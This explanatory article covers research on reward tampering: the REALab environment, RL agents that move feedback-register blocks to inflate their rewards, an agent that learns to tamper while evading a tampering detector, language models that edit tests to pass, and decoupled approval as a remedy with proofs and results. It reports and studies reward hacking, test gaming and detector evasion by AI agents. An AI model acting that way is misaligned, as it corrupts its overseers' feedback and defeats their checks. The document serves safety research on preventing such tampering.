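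An assistant that overwrites one rating is like an agent that pushes the offset block. Making the user more generous, so that every later rating is two points higher, is like pushing the base block. Uesato and colleagues also mention an assistant that steers its user towards preferences that simple rules can describe, which are easier to satisfy. Two blocks cannot represent this, because moving a block adds the same amount to every score and so cannot change how the user ranks the assistant's actions.

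Lasting corruption in REALab is mild because each episode in the experiments begins with the blocks back in place. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own views, pointed out that many real cases have no such reset. An assistant that had rewritten the source code of its reward function would keep learning from the rewritten version.

### Botworld and the case for physics

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge Botworld as a precursor to REALab. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014. It is a grid in which robots collect valuable items, and each robot's program runs on a simple machine that is itself part of the grid. Robots can read each other's programs and take each other apart. For instance, a robot might hand over a valuable item only to a robot whose program is "do nothing ever", and give nothing to one that stands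 still while running a more complicated program.

Botworld embeds the agent's thinking in the world, whereas REALab embeds only the feedback and keeps the agent's thinking outside, where nothing in the simulation can reach it. *Exploring Botworld* recommends the system to people who study formal models of AI, for visualising odd scenarios in which agents run into trouble. Botworld's players write their robots' programs by hand. REALab is for training neural networks with standard algorithms, and an agent there can learn by trial and error that moving a block increases its reward.

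That aim explains why Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to arise from physics. A bucket square or a reset action does one thing, which the designer chose in advance. Blocks obey the same physical laws as everything else in the room, so an agent can tamper with them in any way it can move an object, including ways the designers did not list. The agent may also learn to move objects for ordinary reasons and then use that skill on a register. In a gridworld, by contrast, the designer can block all tampering by forbidding one square.

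REALab's physics simulation has small errors, so a register that nobody has touched does not return exactly the value the provider wrote. An agent may also knock into a block by accident. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy counts as tampering.

### What the blocks cannot express

Kumar and colleagues name several limits of their platform. A register holds a single number, which suits a reward or an approval score but not a sentence of criticism. When the feedback is a demonstrator's chosen action, the provider has to encode the action as an integer. An error of 1 in a reward may not matter much, but the same error in an action's number changes which action it stands for. Uesato and colleagues found that agents that learned by imitation did much worse with embedded feedback, and they largely blamed the register design.

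The registers also allow only simple shifts of feedback. This keeps learning possible, because a shift preserves the difference between a good action's score and a bad one's, whereas replacing every score with a constant would destroy that information. But someone who edits a real ratings file can raise the ratings of only particular actions, and a remedy that depends on uniform shifts would not protect against that.

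The agent cannot change its own code either, because its network, learning algorithm and feedback function all run outside the simulated world. Some later systems lack this separation. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that modify their own harness, the software that surrounds and runs the model. Later versions of the agent inherit these changes, so corruption can build up from one round to the next.

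An agent can solve REALab's tasks by collecting every apple without going near the register blocks. A personal assistant has to talk to the person whose ratings train it in order to help its user, and almost anything useful it does will affect that person's opinions. An agent that leaves the blocks alone has clearly not tampered, but to judge whether the assistant has, someone must decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

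The platform also leaves open where good feedback comes from. In the CFMDP, δ evaluates the query in the actual state of the world, so the agent designer can make the true feedback accurate and study tampering separately from reward gaming. One reader of the 2020 drafts liked the idea of putting feedback into the world but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". Outside a simulation, nobody has the true feedback to compare with what the agent received.

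### A valid but incomplete unit test

Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a unit test. In software, a unit test checks one small part of a program against a known right answer. A program that fails has a fault, but one that passes may still have faults elsewhere.

The REALab paper treats the test as valid because the environment reproduces the structure of the tampering problem, in which a designer wants an agent to do a task but the agent can influence every channel through which the designer could communicate that task. A general solution to that problem should also work when the channel is a pair of blocks. If an agent design learns to move the blocks in this simple world, its designer has reason to expect tampering in more complicated ones.

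REALab leaves its blocks movable because it represents cases where designers cannot secure the feedback mechanism. Uesato and colleagues argue that designers may be unable to keep a sufficiently general agent away from whatever produces its feedback, and the test is of little use to anyone who expects designers always to succeed. In many systems, securing the mechanism is the sensible choice. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a language model write access to the program that scores its answers, but describes this as a stress test, since restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy it studies.

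The argument also depends on agent designers not exploiting the simplicity of the test. An agent penalised for touching blocks might well pass, but only because its designer already knows that tampering happens through the blocks, as Metoyer knew which action to penalise. Giving the agent the true reward directly, without registers, removes the problem being tested. Uesato and colleagues do train such an agent, as an ideal for the other agents to approach and as the source of the approval scores that some of them learn from.

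Passing shows much less about an agent than failing does. As in the gridworlds, an agent may pass because it never discovered how to tamper. Training an ordinary agent in the same rooms can rule this out if that agent learns to move the blocks. But an agent may also pass because the two blocks cannot produce the kind of corruption it would have exploited, and no comparison inside REALab can rule that out.

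## Did ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents tamper in REALab?

An ordinary agent that received its rewards through the blocks tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and collected almost no apples. Uesato and colleagues trained it in 2020, along with an agent of the same kind whose rewards were secure. They describe their study as the first to examine tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies. That is true only if the bucket in Tomato Watering counts as reward gaming rather than tampering, because the A2C and Rainbow agents trained on it earlier also used neural networks.

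### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A door leads to a second room with a large apple worth 10, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Each episode has a time limit.

Uesato and colleagues based their agents on R2D2, a form of deep Q-learning with memory, which helps an agent that sees only what is in front of it. Eighty copies of the agent gathered experience in parallel. Training ran for about 100 million steps over eight hours, and many agents stopped improving long before the end.

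The *reward-trained agent* trained for 24 hours on the task's own reward function, but the rewards reached it through a register that it could move. The *secure-reward agent* received the same rewards directly. The blocks were also in its room, but nothing it did to them changed the rewards it learned from.

After training, the researchers froze each network and ran it for 5,000 episodes. They measured its return, the true reward it collected regardless of the register's value. They counted an episode as tampering if true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point.

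The threshold keeps small errors in the physics simulation out of the count. It is also high, because no single apple is worth more than 10. But one reading past the threshold is enough to mark an episode, so briefly knocking a block counts the same as dragging it for the whole episode. A small, steady shift does not count at all, even though an agent that moved the base block by 8 would gain 8 on every later reading, or 800 over a hundred steps. The tampering rate is therefore informative only alongside the return.

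### What the agents did

Uesato and colleagues also ran a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent gathers objects with positive reward and avoids objects with negative reward. The results for both tasks were:

| Task | Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock Door | Reward-trained | 78% | 1.0 |
| Unlock Door | Reward-trained, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
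| Unlock Door | Secure-reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Unlock Door | Secure-reward, with tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |
| Seek-Avoid | Reward-trained | 68% | 1.6 |
| Seek-Avoid | Secure-reward | 1% | 14.1 |

In Unlock Door, the reward-trained agent collected the equivalent of one small apple per episode, while the secure-reward agent collected the equivalent of the large apple and almost five small ones. The reward-trained agent also neglected the task in the 22 per cent of episodes that did not count as tampering. If it had matched the secure-reward agent in those episodes, its average return would have been at least 3.3.

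An agent that had learned nothing and acted more or less at random could also get a low return and disturb many blocks. Uesato and colleagues mention that random actions often shift the feedback for a whole episode, but they give no tampering rate for a random agent. Metoyer's gridworld agents did fail to learn in this way, staying close to random when they had a reset action.

The reward-trained agent was not failing in that way, because its observed returns were roughly 300 times larger than those of the secure-reward agent, which puts them in the thousands per episode. Random knocks would lower the readings about as often as they raised them. Each episode also started with the blocks back in place, so the agent had to move them again every time. According to Uesato and colleagues, it typically moved a single block to a desired position.

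In Unlock Door, the agent also had a reason to give up the task once it had tampered. If it had dragged the base block far enough to add 30 to every reading, collecting the large apple would add 10 once but end the episode, and the agent would lose 30 for each remaining step. Metoyer's agents lost reward by neglecting their task, but in REALab, abandoning the apples was close to optimal for the observed reward.

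### Tampering by accident

The secure-reward agent gained nothing by moving a block, so its 6 per cent tampering rate measures accidents. It knocked blocks on its way to the apples, and nothing in its training taught it to be careful. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, uses this rate as the standard for "accidental" tampering, and it is the right standard for judging a remedy. A remedy that removes the incentive to tamper should lower the rate to about 6 per cent, but there is no reason to expect it to reach zero.

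The 1 per cent in Seek-Avoid is harder to interpret because the researchers trained the network for that task with a penalty based on the gap between true and observed reward. They did this to get approval scores from a network that avoided tampering. Those scores come from the secure-reward agent's own network, so the 1 per cent probably belongs to an agent that had learned to keep away from the blocks. The researchers report that networks trained without the penalty tampered often in Seek-Avoid, but they give no figure.

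The gap between 68 and 1 per cent therefore probably reflects both secure rewards and a penalty. Without the penalty, the accident rate in Seek-Avoid might have been far above 6 per cent. The returns of 1.6 and 14.1 are better evidence that the reward-trained agent gave up the task there too.

### Penalising tampering with a detector

A designer who can recognise tampering can try to penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled recordings of reward-trained and secure-reward agents. They then trained a new agent on the usual reward minus a penalty that increased with the detector's estimated probability of tampering.

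A penalty alone would not have been enough because it reaches the agent through the same register as the reward. An agent that has added 30 to every reading still gains 25 at each step after a penalty of 5. The researchers therefore also ended the episode whenever the estimated probability passed 0.5, which cut off all later gains.

The detector did well in preliminary tests. On an unseen reward-trained agent, it fired in every episode that contained tampering. When the researchers added it to the secure-reward agent, it ended no episodes, so ordinary apple-gathering did not trigger it. Its signal also helped that agent, whose accidents fell from 6 to 2 per cent with little loss of return.

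An agent that trained against the detector took longer to begin tampering, but ended up doing so in 84 per cent of episodes. In 46 per cent of all episodes it tampered without setting off the detector, because it had found behaviour that the detector missed. The detector therefore cut short fewer than half of the episodes in which the agent tampered. The rise from 78 to 84 per cent is too small to show that the detector increased tampering.

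The advance tests did not predict this because the agents in them had never faced the detector, so those agents tampered in much the same ways as the agents in its training recordings. Once a detector is part of the reward, tampering it detects earns little reward and tampering it misses still earns thousands, so training reinforces whatever the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, a detector that missed nothing would be enough. Theirs was fixed before the agent began learning, so the experiment does not show how an agent would fare against a detector that kept learning from new examples.

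Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a system. Their own detector would have worked for this purpose, since it still fired often enough to reveal the tampering. The danger is an agent that tampers openly early in training and later learns to evade the detector completely. Its designers would see the detections stop and might conclude that the penalty had worked. In REALab, the researchers could check whether the tampering had really stopped by comparing the true feedback with the register.

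### How far two training runs can be trusted

Most of these figures are averages over only two training runs with different random seeds. Running a trained network for 5,000 episodes measures its tampering rate to within about one percentage point, but doesn't show what another training run would have produced. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates differed between seeds by less than 3 points for most agents, but by 20 points across three seeds for the reward-trained agents. They think the very large observed returns made training unstable.

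Larger studies show how much repeated runs can differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models to write code in environments with known loopholes, using 325 runs. For each run they recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. They used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median step for five other runs of the same recipe, and were off by about 24 per cent on average.

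That study measured when exploitation takes over, whereas Uesato and colleagues measured agents that had stopped changing, and those results should depend less on luck. The gap in Unlock Door is also 72 points, more than three times the variation between reward-trained runs. More seeds would probably have changed the 78 per cent figure, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. They would have helped more in comparing the approval-trained agents, some of which differ by only a few points.

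### An incentive that exists and one that training finds

The result also depended on placing the register blocks near the apples, because agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were far away. This placement presumably also made accidents more common.

Moving the blocks farther away barely changes the value of tampering, because the agent needs only a few more steps to reach them. But it makes the agent much less likely to discover tampering by chance. The agent has to happen to reach a block and also push it in the right direction, since a push perpendicular to the measurement axis doesn't change the register's value. In Tomato Watering, by contrast, a single step onto the bucket was enough.

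Uesato and colleagues define what an algorithm *incentivises* as the policy it settles on in the limit, ignoring whether the agent explores enough to get there. Whether a particular system tampers depends on both this incentive and the system's capabilities. They warn that an incentive with no visible effect on present systems could lead more capable ones to tamper. Shah adds that removing the incentive makes a difference to current agents only after they have tried tampering by chance, whereas for a system that reasoned about its options, it could make a difference before the first attempt.

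Language models can also fail to discover a way of cheating that their reward favours. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight models arithmetic puzzles in the form of code files and rewarded them whenever the tests passed. The models could edit the tests as well as the answer. Only two of the eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 per cent happened to contain cheating. When trained again on the same reward, several of these models cheated, two of them in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak.

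The puzzles are not exactly comparable to REALab, because an honest solution to a puzzle gets as much reward as a cheat. Cheating therefore increases reward only when the model cannot find the answer. In REALab, tampering gave hundreds of times more reward than the apples, but distance still kept agents from finding it.

If the researchers had left the blocks far away and reported that the reward-trained agent never tampered, the result would have reflected how well R2D2 explores in that room with that much training. It would not have counted against the theory, which concerns the behaviour that gets the most reward, and it could not have served as a baseline for testing a remedy. It also would not have been safe to assume that the result would hold in a longer or larger training run. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation can take over sooner when a model makes more attempts at each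 problem, probably because a rare exploit is more likely to turn up and be reinforced.

The 78 per cent figure shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can learn to tamper by pushing objects around. It is not an estimate of how often such agents tamper in general, because the researchers chose a layout in which agents could discover tampering. An agent that repeatedly moved the blocks during training, received the higher readings, and still went back to collecting apples would have been evidence against the theory.

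## How does decoupled approval work, and what is proved about it?

Decoupled approval trains an agent on a supervisor's opinion of an action that may not be the one the agent just took. Uesato and colleagues developed it for settings like REALab. The method keeps an action that corrupts the feedback from gaining an advantage over the other actions. It does not protect the feedback or try to detect tampering.

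Moving a block can raise both the next reading and later ones. Decoupled approval removes both gains by changing ordinary reinforcement learning so that the agent learns from approval instead of reward, optimises only the immediate score, and gets feedback on an action sampled separately from the one it takes.

### Approval instead of reward

Approval is a score for how desirable an action is, including its consequences. In Unlock Door, stepping on the sensor that opens the door earns no reward, because only the large apple gives reward. An approver who knows what the sensor does can give that step a high score immediately. Formally, if the approver prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, then the approval score δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂). The scores must rank the actions correctly, but they don't have to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. An *approval-optimal*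 policy chooses the highest-scoring action in every state.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used this kind of feedback to teach a program to play Tetris. People watched the program play and sent it positive or negative signals. It learned to predict those signals and chose the move with the highest predicted signal, on the assumption that the trainer had already considered each move's long-term effects. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while none of the four other learning methods it was compared with had passed five. The trainers judged each move after seeing it, so the scheme did not prevent a move from influencing its own feedback.

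Paul Christiano made the same substitution for safety reasons in his 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, on which Uesato and colleagues build. Such an agent takes the action it expects an overseer would rate highest if the overseer thought about it at length. In a later version, the agent carries out most of its actions, but occasionally it sends a description of an action to a human instead and learns from the score.

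Uesato and colleagues assume that the approver knows the environment well enough for the action with the highest approval to be the one that leads to the most true reward. They do not assume that the approver can recognise tampering. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, considers this a fairly weak requirement. When the personal assistant proposes rewriting its ratings file, the user only has to see that the rewrite would not help anyone, not that it would also corrupt the assistant's training.

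### Optimising one step at a time

An approval score already accounts for what happens later, so the agent does not need to add up future scores. Designers can therefore use a standard algorithm with approval as the reward and a discount factor of zero.

This myopic optimisation also removes the gain from corrupting later readings. An agent that counts only its next score has no reason to cross the room towards a block it could then push, unless the approver likes the route. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a method that also combines myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval. Unlike an ordinary agent, a myopic agent has no incentive to control its states and rewards beyond the current step, but it can still have an incentive to manipulate whoever is giving the current approval.

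That remaining incentive matters because, as with the robot that steps into the shower, a single action can corrupt the feedback about itself. Write c(s′) for the amount that the new state s′ adds to the feedback. An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken then learns from

observed approval = δ(s, a) + c(s′)

Uesato and colleagues proved that a large enough offset outweighs any preference the approver has. Suppose the approver scores an honest action 1 point above a tampering action, and tampering is 20 percentage points more likely to lead to the corrupt state. Any offset above 5 then makes tampering the better choice for a myopic agent.

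### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues explain the last step through a method they consider impractical, *human-in-the-loop approval*. Before each step, the agent sends the supervisor a text description of its proposed action. The supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts, so the action cannot corrupt its own score. If the assistant proposes to rewrite the ratings file, for example, it receives the user's low score while the file is still intact.

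If an agent needs approval before each action, it has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, the *taken action*, and asks about the other, the *query action*. The taken action may corrupt the feedback before the supervisor answers. But because the draws are independent, a query about tampering is no more likely than any other query to coincide with actual tampering, so the corruption does not favour queries about tampering.

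The decoupled reinforcement learning of 2017 gave the agent readings about randomly chosen states. In decoupled approval, the query always concerns the agent's current state, which should make learning more efficient because the feedback covers situations the agent meets.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) separates feedback from influence more strictly. Its *counterfactual oracle* answers questions and usually receives no reward. With a small probability, an answer is hidden from everyone, and an automated checker later rewards the oracle for the answer's accuracy. The oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

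In one test of the idea, a small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit itself, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Because the network learned only from hidden answers, it predicted what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Its error therefore fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

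A decoupled approval agent learns from every step, including steps at which its own action corrupts the feedback. The method therefore relies on the corruption cancelling out on average. To ensure this, Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*, meaning that each state adds a fixed amount to the feedback, whatever the agent asked about. A button that adds ten points to the next score satisfies this assumption, but tampering that replaces every score with the same constant does not. Uesato and colleagues accept that many realistic kinds of tampering also violate it.

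### The policy-gradient algorithm

The version for policy-gradient methods, DA-PG, repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the current policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
4. Receive the observed approval for the query, δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. Change the policy's parameters θ by α × (observed approval) × ∇ log π(k | s).

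In the last step, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and α is the learning rate. The *score function*, ∇ log π(k | s), is the direction of parameter change that makes k more likely. A high observed approval therefore makes the query action k more likely, but the update does not directly reinforce the taken action a. If the agent always set k equal to a, the algorithm would be ordinary policy-gradient learning from approval.

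The main result about DA-PG is that corruption does not change its expected update. Averaging over the random draws of a and k gives

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term on the right is the update the agent would make from uncorrupted approval. In the second term, the average of a product can be written as a product of averages because c(s′) depends on the taken action, the score function depends on the query, and the agent draws the action and the query independently.

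The average of the score function is always zero. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, weighting each action's score function by its probability cancels the division:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The corruption term therefore disappears for any offset that raises the score of every possible query equally, however large it is.

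The same step fails in ordinary approval training because the queried action is also the action taken. The offset is therefore large exactly when the score function points towards the action that caused it, so the average of their product can't be split into a product of two averages.

### A two-action example

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the method with an environment with two actions and two states, where each action leads to its own state. The honest action has a true approval of 1. The tampering action has a true approval of 0, but the state it leads to adds 10 to whatever approval the agent observes.

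An agent trained by ordinary approval observes an approval of 1 when it takes the honest action and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Suppose a decoupled agent tampers with probability p. On average, it observes an approval of 1 + 10p when it asks about the honest action and 10p when it asks about tampering, so the honest action scores higher by 1 whatever the value of p.

The policy-gradient update makes this concrete. Let a single parameter be the log-odds of tampering, and let p be one half. A query about tampering then raises the parameter by half the observed approval, and a query about the honest action lowers it by half the observed approval. With a learning rate of 1, the four equally likely cases are:

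| Taken action | Query action | Observed approval | Change in the log-odds of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

The average change is −0.25, so the agent becomes less likely to tamper. Without corruption, the changes would be −0.5 for an honest query and 0 for a tampering query, which also average −0.25. In ordinary approval training, the only possible changes are −0.5 and +5, which average +2.25. For other values of p, the expected change is −p(1 − p) with decoupling and +9p(1 − p) without it.

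The averages match those of uncorrupted training, but individual updates are much noisier. In the last row of the table, the agent happens to tamper and ask about tampering at the same step, and the update strongly favours tampering. The standard deviation of the changes is about 3.7, compared with 0.25 without corruption, so an agent would have to average over about 220 times as many steps to estimate the update direction equally well.

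Subtracting the average observed approval from each score is a common way to reduce this noise. Here it would lower the standard deviation only to 2.5, because the offset still varies with the taken action. It would work much better if the offset stayed constant, as it would if the agent had moved a base block earlier and then left it alone.

### What the proofs cover

Uesato and colleagues define two ways a learning algorithm can have the right incentives. An algorithm has *aligned update incentives* if its expected update never lowers the policy's average true approval in any state. It has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policies converge with probability 1 to an approval-optimal policy. These are the usual ideas of policy improvement and convergence, except that the policy is evaluated by true approval while the algorithm learns from observed approval.

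The proof that DA-PG has aligned update incentives covers only policies that are mixtures of two fixed policies, with a single parameter z setting the weight on each. If R₁ and R₂ are the true approvals that the two policies earn on average in the current state, the expected change in z is the learning rate times a positive number times (R₁ − R₂). The expected update therefore always shifts weight towards the better policy. With only one parameter, the update cannot overshoot, because more weight on the better policy always means more approval.

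When training a neural network, a step that is too large can lower approval even if its direction is right. An update can also improve the network's behaviour in one state and worsen it in another, because the network uses the same parameters in both. The definition covers only the state in which the agent received the feedback, so it does not cover this second effect.

The result about the expected update is more general and does apply to neural networks. It means that DA-PG behaves on average like policy-gradient learning from secure approval, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Under standard conditions the gradient shrinks to zero, but the policy may then be only a local optimum. Uesato and colleagues guarantee aligned convergence incentives only where the policy's expected return is a concave function of its parameters, so that any local optimum is also a global one.

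### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

DA-QL applies decoupling to Q-learning. The Q-values are now estimates of approval. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and it chooses its query in the same way but with a separate draw. It then updates only the estimate for the query action:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α × observed approval

Because the discount factor is zero, the value of the next state does not appear.

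With an ordinary learning rate, this algorithm can still learn to tamper. At any given moment, a query about the honest action has the higher observed approval on average, but the agent does not ask about both actions equally often, and its habits change during training. Suppose it spends half of its training favouring tampering and half favouring honesty, and at each step it takes the favoured action, and asks about it, with a probability of 95 per cent. The average observed approvals in the two-action example are then:

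| Period | Queries about the honest action | Queries about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent favours tampering | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Agent favours honesty | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All queries together | 1.95 | 9.05 |

The honest action is ahead by 1 in each period, but tampering is far ahead overall. This is because almost all queries about tampering come from the period when the agent was also tampering, so their feedback includes the offset. Most queries about the honest action come from the other period, when there was little corruption.

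Uesato and colleagues call this *confounding*. The query cannot affect the corruption, and the two draws are independent given the current policy. But the policy affects both, so they become correlated as it changes during training.

In their experiment, the Q-value for tampering stayed above the Q-value for the honest action on almost every step. While the agent was tampering, its occasional queries about the honest action returned scores of around 11, so the honest action's Q-value slowly rose. Once that Q-value exceeded the one for tampering, the agent switched to the honest action and began querying mostly about it. The corruption stopped, the observed approval dropped to 1, and the honest action's Q-value fell sharply. The agent then returned to tampering, whose Q-value had hardly been updated and was still high.

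DA-QL with and without the correction receives exactly the same kind of feedback but settles on different behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's feedback function is not enough to establish what it optimises, so they analyse the updates themselves instead of assuming that the agent maximises some utility function.

The correction, a form of *importance sampling*, divides the learning rate by the probability of the query. If the agent asks about tampering 95 per cent of the time and about the honest action 5 per cent of the time, each honest query updates its estimate with a learning rate 19 times that of a tampering query. The larger updates exactly make up for the honest queries being rarer. To keep the learning rate from exceeding 1, the algorithm also sets a minimum probability for asking about each action.

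DA-PG needs no separate correction because its score function, ∇π divided by π, already divides by the probability of the query.

With the correction, the expected learning rate in a given state, β, is the same for every action. The expected change in an estimate is then

β × (δ(s, k) + average offset − Q(s, k))

Subtracting this expression for one action from the same expression for another removes the average offset, leaving an expected update that moves the gap between the two Q-values towards the gap between the actions' true approvals. So if the approver prefers one action and the Q-values do not yet reflect this, the expected update raises the preferred action's Q-value relative to the other's. Uesato and colleagues treat this as the Q-learning counterpart of aligned update incentives, because their definition of those incentives does not fit Q-learning naturally.

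They also prove that, with probability 1, the gaps between Q-values converge to the gaps between true approvals. The Q-values may all be off by the same amount, but they rank the actions correctly, so the policy that follows them becomes approval-optimal. DA-QL therefore has aligned convergence incentives, a stronger guarantee than DA-PG has for most policies.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate stored value for each state-action pair, and an agent that keeps returning to every state. It does not cover the neural networks that Uesato and colleagues trained in REALab, which have to estimate values for situations they have not seen before.

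### A hundred runs of each method

Uesato and colleagues tested how reliably the methods work in the two-action environment by running each one 100 times from random initial Q-values. They drew these values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so some agents began with a strong preference for tampering. For each run, they measured how often the agent's Q-values favoured the honest action. DA-PG does not normally use Q-values, but in this experiment it computed action probabilities from a small table of them.

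| Method | Runs that favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Ordinary approval policy gradient | 0% |

Even in the other 2 per cent of runs, DA-QL favoured the honest action more than half the time. Uesato and colleagues attribute the DA-PG failures to very unfavourable initial values, which led the agent to explore too little to learn. This can happen even though DA-PG's average update is provably correct, because an agent that almost never asks about the honest action has little chance to learn that the approver prefers it.

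Initial values also explain why uncorrected DA-QL succeeded in some runs. When it started with a slight preference for the honest action (initial values of 0 and −1), it often learned to behave honestly. Ordinary approval Q-learning started from the same values and immediately learned to tamper.

Decoupled approval reduces how often an agent sees a corrupted score for tampering. Under ordinary approval training, an agent that tampers on 5 per cent of steps receives such a score on each of those steps. A decoupled agent that tampers equally often receives one only when it also asks about tampering at that step, which happens on about 1 step in 400. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling could therefore help in real systems even when it is incomplete, especially if designers have already added checks that make tampering unlikely at the start of training.

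## Did decoupled approval remove the tampering?

With policy gradients, decoupled approval removed the tampering, as far as could be measured in REALab. The DA-PG agent tampered in 6 per cent of Unlock Door episodes, the same rate as the secure-reward agent, which gained nothing by moving the blocks. The Q-learning version, DA-QL, tampered in 12 per cent. But learning from approval without decoupling had already removed most of the tampering, so decoupling accounts for less of the reduction than a comparison with the reward-trained agent's 78 per cent suggests.

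### Five agents that learned from approval

Uesato and colleagues trained five myopic agents on approval scores that arrived through the register blocks. The two ordinary approval agents always received a score for the action they had just taken, while the other three requested a score for a separately drawn action. One of these three was DA-QL without its importance-sampling correction.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
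|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure-reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Rohin Shah concluded in the Alignment Newsletter that DA-PG tampers only by accident, and suggested that DA-QL's higher rate could be noise. Noise is a doubtful explanation, because DA-QL's rate is 6 percentage points above the secure-reward agent's, more than twice the variation between training runs. That variation is only a rough estimate from two runs per agent. The rate of accidental tampering is also uncertain, since two imitation learners trained on secure feedback tampered in 8 per cent of episodes.

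Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the Q-values, a case the proof does not cover. Alternatively, DA-QL may have been clumsier. It collected about three points less per episode than the secure-reward agent, and an agent that takes a less direct route to the apples may bump into more blocks.

### How much did decoupling add?

The reward-trained agent's tampering rate was 72 percentage points above the secure-reward agent's 6 per cent. For Q-learning, switching from far-sighted reward to myopic approval removed 52 points of this gap. Drawing the query separately removed 7 more and the correction another 7, leaving 6 points of the gap. For policy gradients, approval and myopia removed 60 points and decoupling removed the remaining 12.

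The policy-gradient split is less reliable because the only agent trained on far-sighted reward used Q-learning, so some of the 60 points could come from the change of algorithm. The results also don't separate the effect of approval from the effect of myopia, because the experiment had neither an agent that learned myopically from reward nor one that added up approval scores over many steps.

Decoupling changed the return much less. The DA-PG agent collected 0.3 more than its ordinary counterpart, which is within the variation between runs. DA-QL collected 2.4 more than ordinary approval Q-learning, a clearer difference.

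The ordinary approval agents did well at the task because their tampering was opportunistic. They gathered apples as intended until their route brought them close to a register, threw or carried a block to raise its reading, and then went back to gathering. Uesato and colleagues report that these agents tampered if and only if they met a register on the way.

Myopia explains both parts of this behaviour. A myopic agent has no reason to go out of its way to reach a block. It also loses nothing by finishing the task after moving one, because it ignores the later inflated readings that made the reward-trained agent avoid ending the episode.

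The rates of 18 and 26 per cent therefore depend heavily on where the researchers put the blocks. If no block had stood near a good route to the apples, the ordinary-approval agent might have tampered no more than the secure-reward agent, and decoupling would have had nothing to remove. If every route had passed a block, the ordinary-approval agent would probably have done much worse. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from their results about myopia for the same reason.

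They also expect approval-trained systems in real use to choose between larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller. A single instruction could then set off a long series of movements that ends at the register. A myopic agent with such actions could tamper from anywhere in the room, so decoupling would matter more than it did in Unlock Door.

### A thousand random environments

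The researchers also compared DA-PG with ordinary approval in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. Each had ten states and four actions, with random rewards and probabilities of moving between states. An agent that learned from uncorrupted rewards supplied the approval scores. The corruption function added a fixed amount in each state, on a scale larger than the rewards.

An agent counted as successful if its true return exceeded 80 per cent of the approver's. DA-PG agents succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while agents trained with ordinary approval succeeded in 35 per cent of them. On average, the ordinary-approval agents received more observed approval but less true approval than the DA-PG agents, as one would expect from agents that seek out corrupted states.

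Because the environments were randomly generated, the method's success cannot be due to one room that happened to suit it. The results also go slightly beyond the proofs, which do not guarantee that DA-PG finds the best policy. But all of these environments satisfy the assumption that corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, so DA-PG faced only the kind of corruption it can cancel. Uesato and colleagues believe that REALab does not fully satisfy this assumption, so the smaller Unlock Door result comes from the more demanding test.

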